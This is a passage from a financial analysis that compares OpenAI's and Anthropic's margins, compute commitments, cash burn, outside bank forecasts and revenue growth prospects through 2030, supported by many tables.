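If OpenAI earns $280 billion in 2030, each percentage point of gross margin would be worth $2.8 billion. The company expects gross margins of 52% to 67% in the coming years, having earlier aimed for 70% by 2029. The table applies the 2025 margin, a middle case and the old 70% target to the 2030 revenue.

OpenAI hasn't published a training budget for 2030. Its February forecasts include nearly $440 billion for training. Subtracting the amounts for 2026 and 2027 leaves an average of about $114 billion a year for 2028 to 2030.

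| Gross margin | Cost of serving customers | Left for training and other costs | Left after $114bn of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | $188bn | $92bn | −$22bn |
| 50% | $140bn | $140bn | $26bn |
| 70% | $84bn | $196bn | $82bn |

At a 33% gross margin, OpenAI couldn't pay for training even if it had no other expenses. At 50%, it would have $26 billion left after training for staff, marketing and everything else, which is less than the $39 billion of positive cash flow it forecast in February for 2030. At 67%, the top of its range, it would have about $74 billion left after training, or $35 billion for other expenses after setting aside the $39 billion. OpenAI therefore seems to need a margin close to the top of the range to meet its forecast, unless training in 2030 costs less than the three-year average.

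Microsoft's share could use up much of this money. If OpenAI still paid 20% of its revenue in 2030, it would owe $56 billion, which at a 50% margin is more than it would have left after paying for training. The two companies have been renegotiating the deal, so the rate or the duration may well change.

A lower margin would also make the $600 billion compute target harder to stay within. Of the $665 billion in the February forecasts, about $225 billion was for running models, which is about a third of the revenue implied for the five years. In 2025, running models took 64% of revenue. If that share held, it would cost around $420 billion, and total compute spending would be nearly $200 billion higher with no increase in sales or training.

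OpenAI expected to make much of this improvement right away. Sacra gives projected inference costs of $14.1 billion for 2026. That is 47% of the $30 billion of revenue in the February forecast and would mean a gross margin of about 53%. The 39% reported for the first quarter isn't directly comparable, because it probably includes Microsoft's share and leaves out most free users.

Free users could raise the margin more than anything else. JRJ reports that nearly 100 million people paid for ChatGPT in the third quarter of 2026. That was 8.5% of weekly users, the share OpenAI had assumed for 2030, but the rest still pay nothing. If inference for free users cost $3.9 billion in 2025, each of them cost at least $4.50 a year. OpenAI forecasts that annual advertising revenue per user will rise from less than $4.50 in 2026 to $12 in 2027. On that forecast, advertising would cover the cost of free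 users from 2027 and then become one of OpenAI's most profitable products, provided that free users don't start using much more expensive features.

Weak advertising sales would lower the margin, because a free user costs the same to serve whether or not an advertiser pays. Suppose OpenAI reaches a 67% margin on $280 billion of revenue, of which $102 billion comes from advertising. If it sold half as much advertising to the same audience, revenue would fall by $51 billion and inference costs would hardly change. Gross profit would drop from $188 billion to $137 billion, and the margin to about 60%.

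## Comparison with Anthropic: when each company expects to make money

In February 2026, OpenAI expected to spend more cash than it took in until 2030, while Anthropic aimed to break even as early as 2028, according to The Decoder. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the closest available comparison to OpenAI because it sells similar products, competes for many of the same business customers and rents computing capacity from some of the same suppliers. Its prospectus has been public since October 2026, so outsiders can see much more of its finances than of OpenAI's.

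### The February forecasts

OpenAI's date comes from a cash flow forecast that the company had already revised twice in about a year.

| Cash flow in | Early 2025 forecast | Autumn 2025 forecast | February 2026 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | −$8bn | −$17bn | −$25bn |
| 2027 | −$20bn | −$35bn | −$57bn |
| 2028 | −$11bn | −$47bn | −$85bn |
| 2029 | +$12bn | −$8bn | −$51bn |
| 2030 | +$41bn | +$38bn | +$39bn |

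In early 2025 OpenAI expected positive cash flow in 2029. That autumn it moved the date to 2030. It still expected to reach that date in February 2026, although by then it had raised its forecast for cash burn in 2026–2029 from $107 billion to $218 billion. Its cash flow forecast for 2030 hardly changed.

OpenAI's total cash spending is roughly its forecast revenue plus its cash burn. If revenue grows steadily after 2027, that total would be $55 billion in 2026, $119 billion in 2027, $187 billion in 2028, $220 billion in 2029 and $241 billion in 2030. Spending would more than double in 2027 but rise only 10% in 2030, while revenue rose by about two thirds. Making money by 2030 therefore depends on OpenAI's spending almost levelling off at the end of the decade. OpenAI also now expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, more than it had planned.

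Anthropic's "as early as 2028" was the optimistic end of a range, and it may not be based on the same measure as OpenAI's forecast. Breaking even can mean making an operating profit. A company that buys its own chips can do that well before its cash flow turns positive, because it spreads the cost of the chips over several years in its accounts.

### Customers and margins in 2025

In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic earned $26.3 billion, or 79% of its revenue, from customers who pay for what they use, and the other $6.9 billion from subscriptions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that by September, 11,900 customers were each spending more than $100,000 a year, up from 950 a year earlier.

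OpenAI serves many more free users than Anthropic does, and it hopes to earn money from them through advertising. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic has no plan to sell advertisements. Anthropic also offers a free version of Claude, but most of its revenue comes from paid usage, so its costs and sales tend to rise together.

Relying on large customers has its own risk. Citing Reuters' reading of a draft prospectus, Dina (2026) reports in *'We must pay Google the difference'* that two customers provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 and that many of its largest customers have no long-term contract. Losing a few large customers could hurt Anthropic's sales as much as losing millions of subscribers could hurt OpenAI's.

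| 2025 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $13.07bn | $4.59bn |
| Gross margin | 33% (adjusted) | 40% (projected in December) |
| Operating loss | $20.92bn | $8.06bn |
| Operating loss as a share of revenue | 160% | 176% |

Anthropic's projected gross margin was much higher than in 2024, when it was −94%, according to The Information, meaning the company spent $1.94 on providing its service for every dollar of sales. But the projected margin was only seven percentage points higher than OpenAI's, and free users were probably the main reason OpenAI's was lower.

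Relative to its size, Anthropic lost slightly more than OpenAI in 2025. It spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure, or $1.60 for each dollar of revenue, while OpenAI paid $1.32 for each dollar of revenue to Microsoft alone. Anthropic looked frugal in February mostly because it was smaller and expected to break even sooner. Its 2025 accounts don't show that it used computing more economically.

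Anthropic's net loss for 2025 was much larger than its operating loss, at $42 billion, but about $34 billion of it was a non-cash charge for the rising value of investors' rights, like the one in OpenAI's accounts. Without the charge, the loss was about $8 billion, almost exactly the operating loss. The distortion was greater in the first nine months of 2026, with a net loss of $104 billion and an operating loss of only $1.26 billion, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026).

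### Buying compute before the customers arrive

OpenAI's best argument for its spending is that investment takes two to three years to produce revenue. A company that waits for demand before investing has to turn customers away or rent whatever computing capacity is available at short notice.

Anthropic's results support this. In the third quarter of 2026 it spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term commitments. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the amended prospectus, in which the company says this compute "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year contracts. Anthropic doesn't give the difference in price, but if short-term compute cost 50% more, the same capacity under long contracts would have cost $3.3 billion, and the quarter's $567 million operating loss would have been a $1.1 billion profit.

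In a leaked April memo to staff, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, called Anthropic's compute position a strategic misstep, according to *OpenAI’s Internal Memo Attacks Anthropic*. A competitor's memo is weak evidence, but Anthropic soon acted as if it agreed. In May it announced that it had recently signed agreements for up to five gigawatts of computing capacity with Amazon, five gigawatts with Google and Broadcom, and access to SpaceX's Colossus data centres. The statement appears on the website of GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund.

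Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued the opposite, that buying too much compute even a year too early can ruin a company. A data centre costs the same whether or not customers use it, so a company can fail by buying too early even if it forecasts eventual demand correctly.

Suppose an AI company needs $2 of compute for every $3 of sales and must order that compute in advance. Customers will want either $150 billion of its services next year or, if growth is delayed, only $60 billion.

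| Compute ordered | Customers want $150bn | Customers want $60bn |
|---|---|---|
| $100bn | $50bn profit | $40bn loss |
| $40bn | $20bn profit | $20bn profit |

The large order earns $30 billion more if the growth comes on time and $60 billion less if it comes late. On average, it earns more only if the chance of on-time growth is above two thirds. Even then, a company that can't find $40 billion to cover the loss may go bankrupt before its customers arrive.

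The example leaves out two things that favour OpenAI. Customers that a company turns away may sign with a competitor and stay there for years. And a company with flexible contracts could cancel or postpone part of the large order after a bad year, as Friar says OpenAI can. The example also leaves out that a company that orders too little can rent some more computing at short notice, which favours Amodei. Renting this way cost Anthropic part of its profit in the third quarter but didn't threaten its survival.

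Amodei's argument is about timing and doesn't imply that an AI company should spend little. How much computing a company can safely order depends on how confident it is of next year's sales and how much cash it has. OpenAI's sales stopped growing in October and November 2026, while it was forecasting that revenue would triple the following year, so it faces a real risk of ordering too much. By then Anthropic had much more revenue than in February and was ordering on a scale similar to OpenAI's.

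### Anthropic's results in 2026

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and added its third-quarter results a week later. The quarterly results in the table are unaudited. The first-quarter figures are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth on the previous quarter | Operating result | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7bn | – | −$1.7bn | −35% |
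| Second | $11.6bn | 144% | +$1.0bn | +8% |
| Third | $17.0bn | 47% | −$0.6bn | −3% |

Anthropic made its first operating profit in the second quarter, as Williams (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*. Tully calculates that it took in about $3.45 billion more than it spent in the first half of the year, even after paying for equipment. OpenAI expects its cash flow, measured in roughly the same way, to be positive in 2030. Anthropic achieved this about two years before its own target for breaking even.

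The improvement came from revenue growing much faster than compute costs. Anthropic earned less than 70 cents for every dollar it spent on compute in the last quarter of 2025, and $2.08 two quarters later.

Anthropic's third-quarter loss includes $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations by employees. Without those charges and pay in shares, its adjusted operating margin was 15%, down from 19% in the second quarter (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). OpenAI's adjusted loss in the same quarter was 109% of its revenue.

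It's too early to say that Anthropic has reached lasting profitability. It made an operating profit in only one of the seven quarters in its prospectus, and its positive cash flow may not last. It spent just $482 million on equipment in the first half of 2026 because it rented nearly all its computing. Tully reports that it is now starting to buy chips for some data centres that other companies operate, and chips and other equipment make up around 80% of a data centre's cost.

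Anthropic's growth is also less certain than it was in the spring. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) blames the slower third quarter on models that users disliked, concerns about how Anthropic stores customers' data, and strong competition from OpenAI, but he expects growth to pick up again. Lower prices also reduced the quarter's revenue growth by about $600 million.

Investors were still willing to buy Anthropic's shares. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, proposed an offering of 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. A day later, Anthropic (2026) set the price at $83 and increased the number to 980 million. The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, putting the company on course for a $2 trillion valuation, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026).

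Euronews reports that the sale raised $81.3 billion. The underwriting banks then used their option to buy more shares, and Anthropic (2026) announced when the sale closed that the total had reached 1.127 billion shares. Investors paid $83 a share, or $93.5 billion in all. About $91.6 billion of that went to Anthropic, before fees, and the rest went to existing shareholders. Anthropic also sold shares in a private placement at the same time.

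### Whether Anthropic is still the frugal one

According to the draft prospectus that Reuters saw in September, Anthropic has committed to spend at least $518 billion on infrastructure over a decade, with six partners. It has to pay about 80% of that whether or not it uses the capacity. Dina lists $111.1 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon, $31.4 billion with Microsoft and $161.2 billion in equipment leases tied to Broadcom. These four add up to $413.7 billion, almost exactly 80% of the total, so they are probably the commitments Anthropic has to pay regardless of use.

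Anthropic can leave other deals more easily. For example, its agreements with xAI, now a division of SpaceX, could be worth up to $84.5 billion through 2029, but either side can end them with 90 days' notice. SpaceX could therefore force Anthropic to move the work elsewhere in an emergency, which PitchBook (2026) estimates would cost $3 billion to $5 billion.

The total then rose quickly from one filing to the next.

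| Source | Total | Part that Anthropic can't easily cancel |
|---|---|---|
| Draft prospectus, September | at least $518bn | about 80% |
| Tully's count from the public prospectus, October | $630bn | 70% |
| Amended prospectus, 2 November | $895.4bn | about 76% (by subtraction) |

The November figure has a wider scope, including leases that haven't started and payments as late as 2045, so the $377 billion increase in five weeks doesn't mean Anthropic signed that much in new contracts. About $213.8 billion of the November total belongs to agreements that Anthropic can end or that depend on conditions the parties haven't yet met. But EconoTimes reports that the total leaves out another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under contracts without a fixed price.

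Anthropic has committed to pay $447.5 billion by the end of 2030, which is the best figure for a comparison with OpenAI. The nearest equivalent for OpenAI is Moerdler's estimate of $614 billion in infrastructure contracts over the same period.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments through 2030 | $614bn (estimate) | $447.5bn |
| Third-quarter revenue × 4 | $40bn | $68bn |
| Commitments ÷ annualised revenue | 15 | 7 |

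Anthropic has therefore promised to spend almost three quarters as much as OpenAI, so the February contrast between a frugal company and an extravagant one no longer holds for their plans. Anthropic's commitments are still much more affordable, because they are less than half the size of OpenAI's relative to current sales.

The two companies also still differ in how much cash they have used so far. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, so it had used a net total of about $10 billion since its founding. OpenAI expects to burn more than four times that in 2026 alone.

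Anthropic will need its reserves because it owes $69.8 billion in the year to September 2027, slightly more than its annualised revenue in the third quarter. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. The money from its share sale brings the total to about $238 billion, more than three times the first year's bill. But the commitments then average about $116 billion a year until the end of 2030. Williams concludes that Anthropic, like OpenAI, needs annual revenue of hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup the spending. Anthropic is now taking the risk that Amodei warned about, though it has more sales and cash to absorb a mistake.

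### Gross and net revenue

Anthropic's revenue was 70% higher than OpenAI's in the third quarter, but the two companies count sales differently. Many customers buy Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which keep part of the money. Anthropic reports these sales gross, counting everything the customer pays as revenue and recording the partner's share as a sales and marketing cost, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) confirms that the prospectus uses this method. OpenAI reports sales through Microsoft's Azure cloud net, counting only what remains after Microsoft takes its share, according to The Technology Express.

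Suppose a customer pays $100 for AI services through a cloud company. The cloud company keeps $25, and running the model costs $45.

| | Gross reporting | Net reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $75 |
| Cost of running the model | $45 | $45 |
| Gross profit | $55 | $30 |
| Gross margin | 55% | 40% |
| Partner's share, as a sales cost | $25 | – |
| Profit on the sale | $30 | $30 |

The AI company earns $30 either way, but gross reporting raises its revenue by a third and its gross margin by 15 percentage points. The 2025 gross margins, 40% for Anthropic and 33% for OpenAI, may therefore overstate Anthropic's lead. Profits, losses and cash flow in dollars don't depend on the method, so they are better for comparing the companies.

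Both companies may be following the rules. Under US accounting standards, a company reports gross revenue if it controls the service before the customer receives it, and net revenue if it only helps another company make the sale. Contracts with different cloud companies can therefore require different reporting.

In April 2026, the method may have decided which company appeared larger. Anthropic's annualised revenue was then about $30 billion and OpenAI's about $24 billion. Dresser's memo accused Anthropic of overstating its figure by about $8 billion, an accusation Nusca (2026) reported in Fortune in *OpenAI revenue chief accuses rival Anthropic of goosing revenue projections*. As Gizmodo points out, subtracting that amount would leave $22 billion and put Anthropic behind OpenAI.

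The $8 billion figure looks high. To account for it, cloud companies would have had to keep more than half of what their customers paid if they handled half of Anthropic's sales, or 27% if they handled all of them. Gizmodo describes the treatment of cloud sales as only one of Dresser's objections, so the figure may include other adjustments.

By the third quarter, the choice of method no longer affected which company had more revenue. Taking 27% off Anthropic's $17.0 billion leaves $12.4 billion, still above OpenAI's $10.0 billion. The two would be level only if the cloud companies kept 41% of all Anthropic's revenue.

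### What Anthropic's results imply for OpenAI

In the second quarter, Anthropic's revenue from customers covered its costs, including research and training. This disproves a common objection to OpenAI's plan, that no company can pay for developing leading AI models out of what customers will spend on them. Anthropic's growth also shows that businesses will increase their spending on AI very quickly if they find it useful.

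OpenAI is still far from the same position. Its adjusted costs in the third quarter were $20.9 billion. To earn Anthropic's 15% margin with those costs, it would need revenue of about $24.6 billion a quarter, or $98 billion a year. OpenAI forecasts revenue of $105 billion for 2027, so it could in principle catch up within about a year if it held its costs at the third-quarter level. But in February it expected its cash spending to more than double in 2027.

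OpenAI cannot simply copy Anthropic's route to a profit, because its 2030 forecast relies on advertising, and Anthropic has no record in that business. Anthropic's accounts therefore provide no evidence on whether people will accept advertisements in a chatbot or how much advertisers will pay for them.

Because the two companies compete for the same businesses, some of Anthropic's revenue may also be money that OpenAI would otherwise have earned. If Anthropic's compute costs reach $116 billion a year and it keeps earning $2.08 for each dollar of compute, its revenue will be about $240 billion. If OpenAI also earns its planned $280 billion, customers will be paying the two companies about $520 billion a year, up from an annual rate of about $108 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

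## Outside estimates: bank models and the record of fast-growing companies

In November 2025, HSBC's analysts estimated that OpenAI would need $207 billion of new financing by 2030. They expected it to earn more than $213 billion of revenue in 2030 (Lichtenberg, 2025, *OpenAI won’t make money by 2030*), which was higher than OpenAI's own forecast at the time of about $200 billion. The shortfall came from the cost of cloud services and AI infrastructure, which the bank put at $792 billion from late 2025 to 2030.

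### HSBC's funding gap

Techzine lists the items in HSBC's calculation and describes the largest, $282 billion, as cash that OpenAI will have left over. But the total only makes sense if OpenAI uses up that amount, and Lichtenberg also reports that HSBC expected negative cash flow.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Cash used up through 2030 | $282bn |
| Money from Nvidia and from selling AMD shares | −$26bn |
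| Unused loans and promised investment | −$24bn |
| Cash in hand | −$17.5bn |
| Remaining gap | about $215bn |

HSBC's own result was $207 billion, or $217 billion with a $10 billion safety reserve, so the items very nearly add up.

HSBC's model assumes about 3 billion users in 2030, 10% of whom pay. Those 300 million subscribers are 80 million more than OpenAI was forecasting at the time. ITdaily's *OpenAI Needs more than 200 Billion Dollars by 2030* attributes $129 billion of consumer revenue and $386 billion of business revenue to OpenAI, but these are almost certainly estimates for the whole market, because they add up to more than twice the $213 billion HSBC projected for the company. HSBC expected OpenAI's market share to fall from 71% to 56%. If that is its share of the consumer market, OpenAI would earn $72 billion from consumers and need about 37% of the business market to earn the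 other $141 billion. Even 56% may be too high, because HSBC left Google's Gemini out of the comparison.

| Change to HSBC's assumptions | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|
| 500 million more users | −$36bn |
| 20% of users pay instead of 10% | −$194bn |
| Business market 10% larger | −$14bn (2030 only) |
| Compute costs 10% lower | −$79bn |
| Compute costs of $600bn (OpenAI's February figure) | −$192bn |
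| Compute costs of $856bn (OpenAI's July figure) | +$64bn |

HSBC estimated the first two effects, and the others are simple arithmetic on its figures. The revenue effects hold only if OpenAI can serve the extra customers with capacity it already rents. The $194 billion probably covers several years, since earning it in one year would require 300 million extra subscribers to pay $54 a month each.

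Doubling the share of users who pay would nearly close the gap, but that is a very large change. For the same percentage change, compute costs affect the gap most. A 1% change in compute costs moves it by $7.9 billion, while a 1% increase in subscribers moves it by $1.9 billion.

With the $600 billion that OpenAI announced in February, the gap would shrink to about $15 billion. But HSBC and OpenAI disagree about how much computing that money buys. HSBC expected OpenAI to have about 12 of its 36 gigawatts by 2030, while OpenAI told investors in April that it planned to have 30. Techzine puts the rent for all 36 gigawatts at $620 billion a year, or $17 billion per gigawatt. (Malik, in *Sam Altman’s OpenAI Reportedly Sees 220M Paying ChatGPT Users By 2030*, assigns the whole $620 billion to 2030, which can't be right if most of the capacity opens later.) At HSBC's price, 30 gigawatts would cost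 over $500 billion a year, so OpenAI's target is realistic only if computing is much cheaper than the bank assumed.

HSBC had no access to the contracts, and its analysts called OpenAI's flexibility to adjust its commitments "one unknown parameter", according to PYMNTS's *HSBC Says OpenAI Could Need $207 Billion of New Financing*. They thought OpenAI might have to negotiate an early exit from some leases if money ran short. The $207 billion is therefore best read as the new financing OpenAI would need to meet every commitment on the assumed schedule, and it would probably cut back before it needed that much.

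### Deutsche Bank's forecast of losses

Deutsche Bank looked at cash flow instead of contracts. In late 2025 it expected OpenAI to use up about $143 billion between 2024 and 2029 before making a profit, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s forecast $143 billion loss raises stakes for AI monetization*. The bank's analysts wrote that no startup had ever lost money "on anything approaching this scale".

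OpenAI expects to burn more in 2026 alone than Amazon, Tesla or Uber lost before becoming profitable. Amazon lost about $1 billion over almost five years, and Tesla lost $9 billion over nine. Uber lost about $18 billion over the six years before its cash flow turned consistently positive in 2022. Sevilla and colleagues put Uber's losses at $32.5 billion because they count 14 years of accounting losses.

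Deutsche Bank's estimate soon looked too low. By February, OpenAI itself was forecasting that it would burn $218 billion of cash in 2026–2029, and it has since added $20 billion to its forecast for 2026. Spending affects these totals most. On the February forecasts, 10% more spending over the four years would add about $58 billion to the burn, while 10% less revenue would add about $36 billion.

Outsiders have underestimated OpenAI's revenue too. In May 2025 the forecasting company FutureSearch (2025) predicted annualised revenue of $39 billion by mid-2027, with an 80% chance of it falling between $11 billion and $70 billion. OpenAI passed $40 billion by August 2026, according to the Epoch AI article *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). That was almost a year early, though the figure was well inside the range.

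Some outside forecasts are also less independent than they look. The news site Aigazine reports that Morgan Stanley expected $200 billion of revenue in 2030, including about $77 billion from consumer products other than subscriptions. OpenAI was forecasting the same total that autumn, so the bank may have started from the company's number. Morgan Stanley is also one of the two banks leading OpenAI's planned listing, according to PitchBook (2026).

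### A sceptic's model from 2026

In *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026), Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, argues that OpenAI can't become profitable through growth alone at its 2025 gross margin of 33%. At any margin below 37%, more sales would increase its losses. To break even in cash, it would need a margin of about 54% on $30 billion of revenue, or 42% on $100 billion.

A simple formula reproduces these results:

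cash flow = revenue × (gross margin − 37%) − $5 billion

In the model, OpenAI spends 37 cents of each dollar of revenue, plus about $5 billion a year, on everything other than serving customers. At a 33% margin, it loses four cents on every extra dollar of sales, so growth alone cannot make it profitable.

One reply is that the margin can rise, and it was 39% in the first quarter of 2026. But the formula also leaves out most of OpenAI's training spending. With $35 billion of revenue and a 39% margin, it gives a cash burn of about $4 billion, while OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in 2026. Rolfes's break-even margins are far too low for the company today. They fit 2030 better, when the formula would allow $109 billion for training and other expenses on $280 billion of revenue. That is slightly less than the $114 billion a year that OpenAI's February forecasts imply for training alone. OpenAI's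 profitability depends at least as much on limiting its training spending as on its gross margin.

Rolfes also describes Microsoft's April 2026 agreement to cap its share of OpenAI's revenue at a total of $38 billion through 2030, and estimates that this saves OpenAI $70 billion to $97 billion. If the cap counts payments from 2026 onwards and OpenAI's revenue matches its February forecast, OpenAI would reach the cap around the end of 2028 and would keep the $56 billion that a 20% share would have cost it in 2030. The companies have not disclosed the terms after 2030.

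His other argument concerns the $852 billion at which investors valued OpenAI. If they want a return of 10% a year and cash flow grows 3% a year after 2030, Rolfes calculates that OpenAI must generate around $100 billion of free cash flow in 2030, compared with the $39 billion it forecast in February. This is a good argument against assuming that the valuation follows from the forecast, but it relies on growth dropping to 3% almost immediately. OpenAI forecasts that revenue will still be growing by about 65% in 2030, and an investor who expects several more years of fast growth could accept a much lower cash flow that year.

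Rolfes makes two mistakes that make OpenAI look worse than it should. He calls the $665 billion of planned compute spending "cash burn", and he compares $80 billion of compute commitments for 2028 with revenue of $62 billion, which is OpenAI's forecast for 2027. Revenue on the February path would be over $100 billion in 2028.

Later results have partly contradicted him. In June he wrote that no current data supported the acceleration OpenAI needed to earn $30 billion in 2026, but revenue then rose by nearly half in the third quarter. He also said he would take a more favourable view if the prospectus met any two of four conditions. One was that businesses supply more than half of revenue, which OpenAI says they now do. Another was infrastructure commitments below $400 billion with clear ways to exit them, but Moerdler estimates the commitments at $614 billion.

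### How fast other large companies have grown

Rolfes thought OpenAI's results in early 2026 pointed to only $90 billion to $120 billion of revenue in 2030. History seems to support this lower estimate. The Decoder's *OpenAI needs new scaling laws* reports that Epoch AI found only seven American companies in the past fifty years that grew from $10 billion to $100 billion of annual revenue within a decade. Tesla and Meta were the fastest, at seven years, though Nvidia took only about six by its own fiscal years. The vaccine maker Moderna and the gas exporter Cheniere Energy reached $10 billion quickly, but neither had passed $40 billion.

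| Company | Start | End | Years | Average growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $10bn | $100bn | 10 | 26% |
| Tesla and Meta | $10bn | $100bn | 7 | 39% |
| Nvidia, to January 2026 | $27bn | $216bn | 3 | 100% |
| OpenAI, 2025 to 2028 (February forecast) | $13bn | about $102bn | 3 | 98% |
| OpenAI, 2026 to 2030 | $35bn | $280bn | 4 | 68% |

Nvidia is the strongest counterexample to the historical argument that a company of OpenAI's size cannot grow as fast as it plans to, and that argument is no longer reasonable. Nvidia's row, which uses the revenue in its annual reports, shows an eightfold increase in three years. OpenAI has to match that increase in four years, from a slightly higher starting point.

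Nvidia is an imperfect precedent, however, because it sells chips to companies that are investing in AI, and OpenAI's own plans are part of that demand. Nvidia's growth shows how much those companies will spend before the sales come in, not how much the public and ordinary businesses will pay for AI.

Anthropic is better evidence on that point. You and Bye report that its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $65 billion by the end of July 2026. Some of this growth came at OpenAI's expense, so they also add the two companies' revenues together, which cancels out the effect of customers switching from one to the other. The combined annualised revenue tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in roughly the first eight months of 2026.

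The combined figure counts Anthropic's revenue gross and OpenAI's net. The Hong Kong Economic Journal (2026), citing CNBC, reports that a person familiar with the matter said an earlier $68 billion figure for OpenAI included its partners' total revenue. Including that revenue is more likely to have inflated September's numbers than a mistaken target. It also suggests that the two companies were closer in size than their published figures show. OpenAI told investors that its annualised net revenue had grown 77% in the third quarter.

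A sensible way to judge a growth forecast is to start with how often companies have grown that fast, then adjust for the company's recent results. Morgan Stanley (2026) uses OpenAI to illustrate this method, which is based on Bayes' theorem. In autumn 2025 OpenAI forecast revenue of $145 billion in 2029, which would require growth of 108% a year from $3.7 billion in 2024.

Suppose the historical record gives a company a 1% chance of reaching such a target, and a very good year is six times as likely for a company that will reach it as for one that won't. The chance rises to about 6% after one very good year and about 27% after two. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why neither a poor historical record nor two excellent years should settle whether a company will reach its target. OpenAI is well ahead of the 108% path, which would have given it $16 billion in 2026 instead of about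 $35 billion. It now needs to grow about 61% a year to reach $145 billion in 2029.

Sales stalled in October and November, which should lower the estimate because stalls are more common among companies that miss such targets. There are too few comparable companies to say precisely by how much.

### The markets OpenAI would sell to

OpenAI's forecast revenue of $280 billion would nearly match Microsoft's total revenue of $282 billion in the year to June 2025. Each part of the forecast would also make OpenAI one of the largest companies in an established market. The comparisons below come from the companies' reported results for 2025.

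| Part of OpenAI's revenue | Forecast for 2030 | Comparison in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | $102bn | Google $295bn, Meta $196bn |
| ChatGPT for companies and the API | $117.5bn | Amazon's cloud business $129bn |
| Subscriptions and other consumer sales | about $48bn | Netflix $45bn |

The business markets are easily large enough for the sales OpenAI forecasts. The research firm Gartner put worldwide spending in 2025 at about $1.2 trillion for software and $723 billion for public cloud services, two categories that overlap. OpenAI's forecast business sales for 2030 would be about 10% of that software spending or 16% of that cloud spending, and a smaller share of 2030 spending if the markets keep growing. In HSBC's model, OpenAI earns about $141 billion from businesses in 2030, more than the company forecasts.

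The difference is in consumer revenue, which OpenAI forecasts at $150 billion. That is more than HSBC's apparent estimate for the entire consumer AI market, $129 billion, and about twice what the bank's figures imply for OpenAI. Most of the $150 billion depends on advertising. By Rolfes's count, Google took around 17 years to reach $100 billion of advertising revenue and Meta took around 15, while TikTok's owner, ByteDance, hasn't reached it despite having more than 1.5 billion users. OpenAI plans to reach it in about four years, while competing with companies that have spent more than a decade learning what people buy.

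Existing markets may be the wrong limit for a new kind of product. In September 2025, Fortune (2025) quoted a sceptic who calculated that AI companies would need to raise their revenue from $20 billion to $480 billion to earn an adequate return on their data centres, and who doubted they could do so soon. Less than a year later, You and Bye cited an estimate that the whole generative AI market was approaching $200 billion a year. The market grew much faster than he expected, although the two figures may not cover the same products and the investment that needs a return has also grown.

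### Why the growth might continue

You and Bye offer the best reason to think OpenAI could keep growing quickly. Adoption of a new product usually slows after a few years, once most of the likely customers have it. But AI companies keep releasing models that can do new kinds of work, and each may bring in a new group of customers. OpenAI earned only $28 million in 2022, before ChatGPT had much effect, and was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year in 2023. Growth then slowed until around the end of 2025, when coding agents became good enough to set off another surge. If models learn to take on large projects or most office work, growth could surge again.

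You and Bye argue that many companies have yet to adopt the AI that already exists. If the two companies' combined revenue passes $300 billion a year by August 2027, they expect AI to eventually become a trillion-dollar industry, even if the models stop improving then.

They also caution that coding agents may have caused a single jump in growth that is already fading. Combined revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026 but took about four months to double again. Growth must also slow eventually, since tripling every year would make AI revenue as large as today's world economy in about six years. OpenAI's forecast already allows for much slower growth, and the company could reach $280 billion without tripling its revenue in any single year. Keeping its market share is the harder problem. In a trillion-dollar industry, it would need 28% of all sales while competing with Anthropic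 and Google for the same customers.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on a podcast in late 2025 that OpenAI had beaten every business plan he had seen (Fortune, 2025). Microsoft is a large shareholder, so he is hardly neutral. On the same podcast, Sam Altman said he would love to see doubters bet against OpenAI's shares and "get burned". OpenAI's record since then is mixed. It is on course to beat its February revenue forecast for 2026, but its annualised revenue at the end of November was about 20% below its internal target, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI is reportedly struggling to raise $20 billion* (2026).

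Even if OpenAI's sales grow fast, it may not make a profit. Sevilla and colleagues think that AI companies could eventually earn trillions of dollars by automating work, enough to cover development costs even with thin margins. The main objection, which they also raise, is that research costs might rise as fast as revenue. Competition could push OpenAI's costs up this way, because a company that stopped training new models to save money would risk losing its customers within months. Sevilla and colleagues reply that an industry with a few large sellers can be very profitable, particularly if customers find it hard to switch. The price cuts of 2026 suggest that switching is still fairly easy.

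## Fundraising: who pays until OpenAI makes money

In July 2026, OpenAI expected to spend $278 billion more cash than it took in from 2026 to 2030. Investors, lenders and suppliers have to provide the difference until sales cover the company's costs. By early December it had about $130 billion and was struggling to raise another $9 billion.

### How the forecast of cash burn grew

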